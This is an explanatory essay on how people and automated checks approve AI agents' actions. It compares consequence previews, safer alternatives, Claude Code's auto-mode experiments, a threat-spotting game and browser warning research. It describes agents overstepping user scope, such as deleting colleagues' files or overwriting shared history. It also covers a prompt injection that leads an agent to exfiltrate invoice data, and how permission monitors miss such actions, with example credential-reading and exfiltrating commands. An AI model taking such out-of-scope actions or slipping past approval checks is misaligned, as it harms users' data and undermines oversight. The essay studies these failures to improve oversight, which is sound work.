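# Consequence previews and safer alternatives when people approve AI agents' actions

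## What an approval prompt asks, and two ways to change it

An approval prompt is a screen that pauses an AI agent so that a person can decide whether a proposed action may run. An AI agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it change files, send messages, run commands or spend money on someone's behalf. Mistakes in this work affect other people and their data, and most agents on the market stop for a person's approval before at least some actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents as they stood in April 2026 and found such prompts in 15.

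The simplest approval prompt shows the action and lets the user approve or deny it. Designers can add a consequence preview, which states, before the user decides, what the action would change, send, spend or expose. They can also add a safer alternative, an option that serves the user's goal with less risk. A prompt can include either, both or neither. Each addition needs its own evidence, because a benefit from previews doesn't show that safer alternatives help. No published experiment on agent approvals appears to vary the two separately.

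### How a proposal becomes an action

A language model on its own produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run an outside function, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The call contains an identifier and the tool's name and input, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, documentation for developers who use the company's Claude models. The model can't run the tool itself, so other code performs the operation and the result goes back into the conversation (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

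Engineers call the program around the model a harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions that grew out of building one, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". If the model asks to delete a file, whether the file is deleted depends on the code the harness's builders wrote.

Software built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, follows a typical sequence. The harness first checks each tool call against standing rules that forbid or allow certain actions, and against the mode the user has chosen. If these checks don't determine whether the call can run, the harness passes the tool's name and input to a function written by the application's developer, according to Anthropic's guide to user approvals. Execution stays paused until that function returns an answer, however long that takes. The same function draws the screen, so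 the developer chooses how much the person sees.

If the person approves, the tool runs with the input the model wrote or an edited version of it. If the person denies, the tool does not run, and the model receives a message with the reason and can try something else. The denial thus serves partly as an instruction, so its wording matters. Joshi wants every refusal to name its source and state that the action was not performed, because a model may work around a vaguer message. Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently.

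Approvals can also arrive hours after the agent asked. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the complete call and resumes from the saved copy, so the call runs with the parameters the approver saw. The agent can do other work in the meantime. But saving the call doesn't prevent changes to the files or data it acts on. If a colleague adds files to a folder before the approval arrives, an unchanged command may delete more than it would have when the agent proposed it.

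No common standard specifies what an approval prompt should look like. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it mandates no particular interface.

### One request on three screens

Take a small office whose shared drive is nearly full. Someone tells an agent to delete the old files from the shared folder, and the agent proposes a shell command, that is, a line of text for the operating system to carry out:

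`find /shared/projects -type f -mtime +365 -delete`

A bare prompt shows that line and two buttons. A reader who knows the syntax can work out that the command deletes every file under the folder whose contents have not changed for more than a year. Other readers will recognise only the folder's name and the word "delete". Neither group learns which files the command would delete. These could include a letter template that the office opens every week but never edits, or a two-year-old contract still in force. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar request, to delete all the .tmp files in a project. They point out that nobody can judge its safety from the wording alone, because that depends on how the user's project is laid out and how the user works.

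With a consequence preview, the same prompt might read (the figures are invented):

> Delete 1,240 files (38 GB) from /shared/projects.
> 31 of them are in the Contracts folder. Colleagues opened 86 of them in the past month.
> No backup of this folder exists.
> Approve / Deny

With a safer alternative and no preview, it might read:

> find /shared/projects -type f -mtime +365 -delete
> Approve / Deny / Move these files to an archive drive instead

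The preview gives the person a reason to hesitate, but they can act on it only by refusing. With the alternative, they have another option but may see no reason to take it. The two overlap a little, since a person offered an archive button can infer that the deletion is permanent. Researchers testing alternatives would have to account for that inference, or they might attribute to the extra option an effect that a plain warning would have had.

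### What a preview can contain

The most basic preview shows an action's exact arguments, such as the tool, folder and age limit, but prompts often omit even these. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens. The plainest, which stood in for a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action without its arguments. Wang and colleagues found that some products show only "Allow this action?", while others print the raw command or add a note on the risk. Some show a diff, a comparison of a file before and after the change. The richer displays mostly accompany file edits and whole plans. Shell commands usually appear only as one raw line, even though their text reveals the least about their effects.

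A call's arguments are useful only if they are the real ones, and Hossain and colleagues take them from a record of the call itself, never from the agent's paraphrase. In the office example, the paraphrase "clean up old project files" could describe a command aimed at `/shared/projects` or one aimed at all of `/shared`.

An action's effects can depend on where it runs as well as on its arguments. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command used to delete a program's build files and rebuild it. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In one of the paper's two workspaces, the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and its entire history.

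Software can observe an action's effects by running it in an isolated copy of the environment and recording what changes. Or a model can predict the effects by reading the command and related files. Prediction takes fewer resources and carries no risk of side effects, but it can be wrong in just the cases that matter, where a script does more than its name suggests. Observation doesn't work for every effect. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that shows people what their shell scripts do, simulates file changes faithfully by sending them to a temporary layer over the real files, but it can't do this with a print job. For such effects, the paper suggests stopping just before the effect, showing the person what the script is about to do, and offering options for how to proceed. This would put a preview and a set of alternatives on the same screen.

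Some actions look harmless even when their effects are fully visible. In the main example of Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through the job, a note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The problem is in the file's lineage, the record of what data it was made from. A preview has to include both that lineage and the user's original restriction for the person to notice the problem. The same thing could happen with the shared folder. If the user had said at the outset to keep the audit papers, and the agent had since moved them into a subfolder called "misc", a list of 1,240 file names would hardly reveal that they were there.

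Whether an action can be undone also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions for approval by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone can reverse it. A mistaken deletion is only a nuisance if the server keeps deleted files for a month, but the data is lost if the server keeps nothing. Any claim that there is a backup needs checking before it appears in the prompt, because it offers little reassurance if the agent's login can erase both the backup and the original. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a snapshot controlled by the same account as the original data may disappear along with it.

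### What an alternative can offer

Safer alternatives differ in what they narrow or replace, and each costs the person something.

| Alternative | In the shared folder | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower action now | Delete old files in the "exports" subfolder only | Less space freed |
| A narrower lasting permission | Let the agent delete files in "exports" from now on, and nowhere else | Later deletions there run with no prompt |
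| A reversible version | Move the files to an archive drive, or back them up first | Extra storage and a later clean-up |
| A different route to the goal | Compress the old video files | Time, and slower access to the videos |

Unlike the other options, the lasting permission is safer only when compared with a broader lasting permission. It is riskier than a single approval because nobody will review the later deletions. Such grants can also outlive the job that prompted them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents, including Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work. In Cowork, permission to delete files in a folder did not carry over to a new session, but it remained when an old session was reopened. The researchers found no way to withdraw it from inside the app, short of uninstalling the app. Limiting a permission to certain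 folders, recipients or effects reduces what a leftover grant can do, but does not make it expire.

The other three depend on what the user wants, which can't be determined from the command alone. If the office wants to free up space, an archive on the same drive doesn't help. If it has promised clients to erase their records after a fixed period, archiving them as the "reversible version" of deletion breaks that promise, because the records can still be restored. Suggesting a different route to the goal requires knowing even more about the goal. An alternative can therefore be less risky and still fail, so a test of alternatives has to check both whether the person's task got done and whether harm was avoided.

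The alternatives also reach the agent in different ways. A developer who follows Anthropic's guide can narrow an action by editing the tool's input before the tool runs, for instance by swapping one folder for another. To suggest a new route, the developer usually blocks the call and gives the agent guidance, and the agent then writes a new proposal. That proposal may be better or may have its own problems, and a person or system has to judge it too.

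### Two rates for judging an approver

Two rates together show whether a change to the prompt helps. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that the approver lets through, and the legitimate approval rate is the same share for harmless, wanted proposals. The goal is a low unsafe rate and a high legitimate rate. Hossain and colleagues report both because a prompt can lower the unsafe rate by making people reject everything.

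Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are fine.

| Approver | Harmful proposals approved | Unsafe approval rate | Harmless proposals approved | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Approves everything | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80 of 80 | 100% |
| Reads carefully | 4 of 20 | 20% | 72 of 80 | 90% |
| Reads with great suspicion | 2 of 20 | 10% | 48 of 80 | 60% |

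Someone who denies every proposal has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but their agent never does anything. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants who saw the conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the violating proposals and 91.7% of the benign ones.

Choosing between the careful reader and the suspicious one requires knowing how common harmful proposals are. In the table, the suspicious reader stops two more harmful actions than the careful reader and refuses 24 more harmless ones. At the same rates, if only 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, the careful reader lets 2 harmful actions through and refuses 99 harmless ones, while the suspicious reader lets 1 through and refuses 396. Refusing 297 more harmless actions to stop one more harmful one might be reasonable for bank transfers but excessive for scratch files. Overall accuracy doesn't show this tradeoff, since someone who approves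 everything in the second case is right 99% of the time but stops no harmful actions.

Both rates are defined for two possible answers, and offering a safer alternative adds a third. If someone chooses archiving over a harmless deletion, the legitimate approval rate falls, even though the person may be content with the result. If the proposed action was harmful, choosing the alternative prevents the harm only if the alternative is itself safe. Studies of alternatives therefore have to count that choice separately and track its outcome.

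The approver can be a person or a language model. Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers, while in the system that Wu and colleagues built, a language model reads a report of each command's effects and decides whether to approve it. Either experiment can yield the two rates, but results for a model do not establish how people behave. A model can work through several kilobytes of technical evidence for every command, whereas a person in the middle of other work may look at the screen for only a few seconds. People also tend to pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. In the tests reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), human testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

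## Approve or deny alone: the tests of Claude Code's prompts

The figure of 13.6% comes from a test of the approval prompt in Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can approve a shell command, deny it, or tell the program to stop asking about similar commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic defended the change by citing the test and data from ordinary use.

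### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run anything harmful. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

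The testers blocked 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The unsafe approval rate was 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers stopped six. A person clicking through prompts this way would have added almost no protection beyond auto mode.

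Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands that came later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain this, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the drop compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so most of the failure was present before testers had seen many prompts.

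The testers had none of their own files at risk, and some may reasonably have assumed that nothing on a test machine was worth protecting. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic was also judging its own product, in the article that announced the new default. The article doesn't list the commands it calls clearly dangerous. It also doesn't report how often the testers approved legitimate commands, or how often auto mode did in the same sessions.

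These weaknesses still seem unlikely to reverse a lead of 800 to 6 on commands of this kind. But the 13.6% comes from people who had nothing to lose and had not been warned to expect danger, so it could be quite different for someone working on a company's live database.

### Approvals in everyday work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March 2026 the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Such a high rate suggests that people click reflexively but doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposals if one in 100 were harmful. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and points out that users reject 39% of the full plans Claude presents. But people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is unsafe.

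Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of how they feel about them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or JavaScript, which amounts to allowing almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, so a better prompt can't help in those sessions.

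Anthropic's other comparison looked at actual harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database, one that a live service depends on. At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

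These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both modes had the same total number of sessions and that serious unrequested harm occurred in 50 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes had done equal harm. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the systems also flagged attempts that it had already blocked.

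Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice kept manual approval for the work where mistakes do the most damage, which would raise the manual figure even if the prompts worked well. The flagged sessions are consistent with the experiment but would not be persuasive without it.

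### What players missed in a browser game

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a game that tests how well people spot dangerous commands. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny an imaginary coding agent's commands, according to *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the Scale X post that introduced the game. They lose points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. The average player missed a third of the threats, but the miss rate varied widely by type of threat.

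| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, an attempt to delete everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hostile job to the machine's schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown address; installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

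Of 37 threats, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. The command runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sends the results of the analysis to an outside address. Players also often missed two similar commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`. Together the three had a miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that send data out or run untrusted code.

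Players also blocked many harmless commands that looked alarming. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, a routine way to delete files from an earlier build, 45% of the time, but refused `npm run analyze`, which stole data, only 35.3% of the time. This suggests that players were judging commands by their appearance.

Players could not tell from the screen whether one command, `cat ~/.zshrc`, was safe to approve. It prints a file of personal settings, where some developers keep secret keys. Players split almost evenly, with 45.9% approving. A preview that showed whether the file contained any keys would have resolved the uncertainty.

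Some players avoided missing threats by refusing many commands. While 35.2% of players caught every threat they met, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

The overall miss rate can't be applied to real work. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew the game was testing whether they could spot them, so they had more reason to read closely than they would during ordinary programming. The clock, however, pushed them to read less closely. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again near the end, possibly from fatigue, though Wauters notes that players may also have been rushing to fit in a few more commands. The differences between types of command are more trustworthy because the same conditions applied to all of them.

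With a plain prompt, people let through about 86% of the harmful proposals in Anthropic's experiment, 55% in the study by Hossain and colleagues and a third in the game. The tests differed in their commands, their participants and how strongly people expected danger, so there is no single human error rate to compare a new prompt against. To find out whether a preview helps, a designer has to test it against a plain prompt on the same actions.

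### Not reading, and not being able to tell

Someone may approve a harmful command because they didn't read it, or because they read it but couldn't tell what it would do. If the commands in Anthropic's experiment were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, the experiment mostly concerns inattention. People don't stop understanding a command after 50 prompts, so a lack of understanding can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

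For other commands, such as `make clean && make`, careful reading isn't enough because the effects depend on files that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, an everyday command for compiling a program. If the project relies on a malicious package, the build can read the user's private login key and change their command-line settings.

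Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports fell into both groups. Both problems therefore occur in real use, and many users had opted out of approving actions before any prompt could inform them. The counts don't show how common each problem is, because people post about spectacular losses more readily than about near misses.

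A consequence preview addresses the second problem. For `npm run analyze`, it might read "Sends the analysis results to api.bundle.track, an outside address." It helps with inattention only if people look at it, and the game gives some reason to doubt that they would. The agent's log showed the full script just above the prompt, and nearly two-thirds of players approved the command anyway. They may not have looked at the log, or they may have seen the script and taken it for ordinary reporting. Asking them afterwards what the command would do could have distinguished these explanations. A plain sentence inside the prompt might have worked better than a line of code above it, but Wauters didn't test one.

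In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than among the rest.

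Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that warning users about agents in general will fix the problem, though it doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and access to personal data. The survey can't show whether this is because diffs give people something definite to check or because careful people are more likely to inspect them.

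Over a longer period, habituation becomes hard to tell apart from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

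Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals, and they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. Reviewing a finished change is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt in the middle of a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes some repeated approvals by software practitioners to fatigue and the pressure to deliver. A product that infers what its user wants from past approvals may therefore be relying on approvals given without thought.

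### A better check instead of a better prompt

If people don't read prompts, improving the prompts may be the wrong fix. Auto mode isn't subject to fatigue, and it blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepted in August 2026 that it was a better solution than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

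The check has two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no, and anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision, and the results of tools, which might contain planted instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model is supposed to judge the script's contents as well as the command that starts it, which few people would go back and do for every command.

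Some effects still stay hidden. Willison imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a second package that steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary test setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

Anthropic's own earlier results were also worse than the 89%. In March it tested the check on 52 real cases of overreach, where an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user asked. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.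 The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

An independent test had much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents jobs such as cancelling tasks and cleaning up old files. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions that went outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The checks in OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively.

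The kind of command tested explains much of the difference from Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was supposed to be clear from the command. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary command was aimed at the wrong thing, such as another person's files, and the user hadn't said whose files the agent could delete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool output. More capable models didn't reliably do better, as might be expected when the deciding fact is missing.

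When the researchers added the rule to the request, Claude Code's check approved 8% of the same out-of-scope actions, compared with 67% when it rejudged them under the original wording. Wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the jobs with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, because the researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's answer key, and real users forget to mention things.

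The user often knows the missing rule. Someone who asked for a clean-up and then read "40 of these files belong to a colleague" could see at once that the agent had gone too far, whereas an automated check would have to infer this without the rule. That is a reason to keep a person in the decision and show them a preview, although Yang and colleagues didn't test their cases with people. It is equally a reason to get the rule from the user before the work starts.

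It doesn't justify a prompt for every command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user has reviewed the actual result. It prompts the user beforehand only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as they did without it, with fewer interruptions. The researchers didn't test whether people judge changes better when they review them together. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

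## Browser security warnings: explaining the danger and promoting the safe choice

Browser makers dealt with users' inattention and confusion years before AI agents existed. When a browser detects a possible attack, it stops the page from loading and shows a warning, and the user can turn back or continue anyway. Designers have tried to improve these warnings by explaining the danger better and by making it easier to turn back than to continue. People see the warnings during ordinary browsing, so researchers have measured millions of real decisions.

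### Twenty-five million warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25,405,944 warnings seen by Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage data with the browsers' makers. It measured how often people clicked through a warning and continued to the page.

| Warning | Possible danger | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | The site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
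| Phishing | The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | Someone may be intercepting the connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, which was better than researchers had expected from earlier laboratory studies. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

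The warnings also differed in accuracy. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but a badly configured server could trigger an SSL warning with no attacker involved. That may be why people ignored SSL warnings more often, but it doesn't explain why Chrome users ignored them twice as often as Firefox users.

Getting past the SSL warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks made much difference, because 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to get past than Firefox's and still had the higher click-through rate.

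A better explanation is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome kept repeating the warning. Suppose someone leaves one site after seeing a warning but visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour.

Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), tested this by randomly varying how long Chrome remembered such decisions. Across 1.6 million warnings, people turned back 56% of the time when Chrome forgot their decision at the end of the browsing session, and 75% when it remembered for three months. The rate rose partly because people who had chosen to trust a site no longer added a click-through at every visit. Similarly, if Claude Code stopped prompting for routine commands, its 97% approval rate would probably fall even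 if nobody read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Remembering decisions for longer also makes mistakes last longer. When an old decision expired and the same warning reappeared, 16% of people in the session group turned back this time, compared with 26% in the three-month group. Chrome settled on one week as a compromise.

The 2013 data also suggest that an explanation belongs in the main text of a warning. Chrome's SSL warning named the specific fault there. People clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate (a site's proof of identity) from an untrusted issuer, but only 57.4% of those about an expired one. Firefox named the fault in a later dialog, where the type of fault made little difference to whether people continued. This comparison is imperfect, because only people who had already started to bypass the warning reached that dialog. There is clearer evidence that people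 rarely open optional explanations. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". If an agent's approval prompt puts the list of affected files behind a similar link, few people are likely to see it.

### Prompts that look like boilerplate

People can also bring habits from other software to a prompt they have never seen. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology.

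Böhme and Köpsell argue that people have learned to accept the licence agreements that interrupt software installation, so the more the dialog resembled one, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. The dialog asked for consent rather than warning of an attack, so a lower acceptance rate wasn't necessarily better. But the finding may help explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. An approval prompt with familiar buttons could trigger a habit formed elsewhere.

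### Changing the words and the layout

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning, work that Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the danger and make an informed decision or, if that proved impossible, at least not continue to the site.

The old warning had the headline "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph about credentials and operating systems. The new headline was "Your connection is not private", and the text below it said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The text's reading level dropped from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade on a standard readability scale.

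The team also changed the layout, which had given both choices equal prominence. In the new design, a bright blue button took the user back, while the link to continue was plain grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because visual cues promote the choice the designer recommends.

For a month in 2014, Google randomly assigned a small share of people using pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

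| Text | Layout | Turned back | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, and the new layout with a grey background added another 26.2. The effect of the clearer text may have been slightly larger, because its "continue" button was a little bigger than the original. No group saw the old text in the new layout, so the experiment can't show whether the layout would have worked as well without the clearer text. It also can't separate the effects of the prominent blue button and the hidden link.

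After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of people turning back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Novelty is unlikely to explain the increase, especially as most users saw at most one SSL warning a month.

### People turned back without understanding why

Felt and colleagues tested comprehension in a separate survey with 7,537 responses. Each person saw a picture of a warning in a neutral layout and answered one question about it. The warning used either the new text or the text from one of four existing browser warnings.

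One question asked respondents what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text, but guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With the new text, only 18% correctly chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text, and 65% thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. People recognised that an attack was more likely to succeed on a banking site than on a film site, but equally well with every version.

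The survey and the field experiment show that a warning design can nearly double the share of people who turn back even though its text leaves most readers confused. A high rate of safe choices is therefore not evidence that people understood the warning. Because the survey and the experiment involved different people, they can't show whether the individuals who turned back understood the danger.

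The field experiment also doesn't show how many attacks the new design stopped. Google didn't know which warnings were about real attacks, so it couldn't calculate equivalents of the unsafe and legitimate approval rates. Weinberger and Felt believe that false alarms are much more common than attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 1,000 warnings concern a real attack and that people respond to real and false alarms alike. Raising the share who turn back from 30.9% to 58.3% would then stop about three more attacks and about 270 more harmless visits.

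### Protection or manipulation

One reason to steer people toward the safe choice is that they spend little time on warnings. Chrome users made half of their decisions about SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds, which isn't long enough to learn how someone might intercept a connection. Turning back is usually a minor inconvenience, while continuing can expose someone's password, or do worse harm if a government is intercepting the connection to find dissidents. People who know what they are doing can still continue.

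One argument against making it hard to continue past a warning is that the person who continues may be right. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings*, an account of Firefox's redesign of its warnings, points out that an informed user may know that a particular certificate error is harmless. Mozilla therefore promoted the safe choice without adding many obstacles to continuing. The blue button reads "Go Back (Recommended)", and the grey button behind "Advanced" reads "Accept the Risk and Continue".

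Some people may also miss the hidden link and switch to another browser, which might not protect them any better. Felt and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happened, but they found no complaints about it in Chrome's help centre. In Mozilla's 2018 survey, the share of people who said they would try another browser was 29 to 60% lower with the new warnings than with the old ones. This is encouraging, but people may not do what they say they would, and Mozilla had changed the text and layout together.

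The more serious objection is that a prominent button can attract clicks whether or not it is the right choice. Cookie banners use the same technique when they make "Accept all" the brightest button to get people to agree to tracking. Users who follow the prominent button without understanding the danger can't notice when the recommended option is wrong, so their safety depends on the designer's judgement.

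For SSL warnings, that judgement was usually sound, and the evidence favours Google's decision. The same evidence would be much weaker support for a prompt that often recommends the wrong option.

### Fewer warnings, and a new one

Later research found no single reason why people ignore browser warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Their reasons varied with the situation, and habituation did not dominate. That may be because browser warnings had become better and rarer, so the finding may not apply to agents that ask for approval dozens of times in a session.

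Chrome has since added another warning, for public websites that don't offer an encrypted connection. An attacker can alter a page from such a site on its way to the user. Google offered the warning as an option in 2022 and turned it on for everyone in October 2026, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

Google waited to warn Chrome users about unencrypted sites until the warnings would be rare. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that between 95% and 99% of page loads in Chrome had been encrypted since about 2020. Chrome further reduces the number of warnings by exempting private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, where an attacker would need to be on the same local network. It also doesn't repeatedly warn people about unencrypted sites they visit regularly. In a trial, the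 median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people turned back, so the trial doesn't show whether the warning changes decisions.

### Why agents are a harder case

A browser can recommend turning back regardless of why someone wants to visit a site, because staying away rarely causes harm in itself, though the person may be annoyed or miss something they need. When someone is deciding whether to approve an agent's action, the option that looks cautious can be more dangerous than the alternative.

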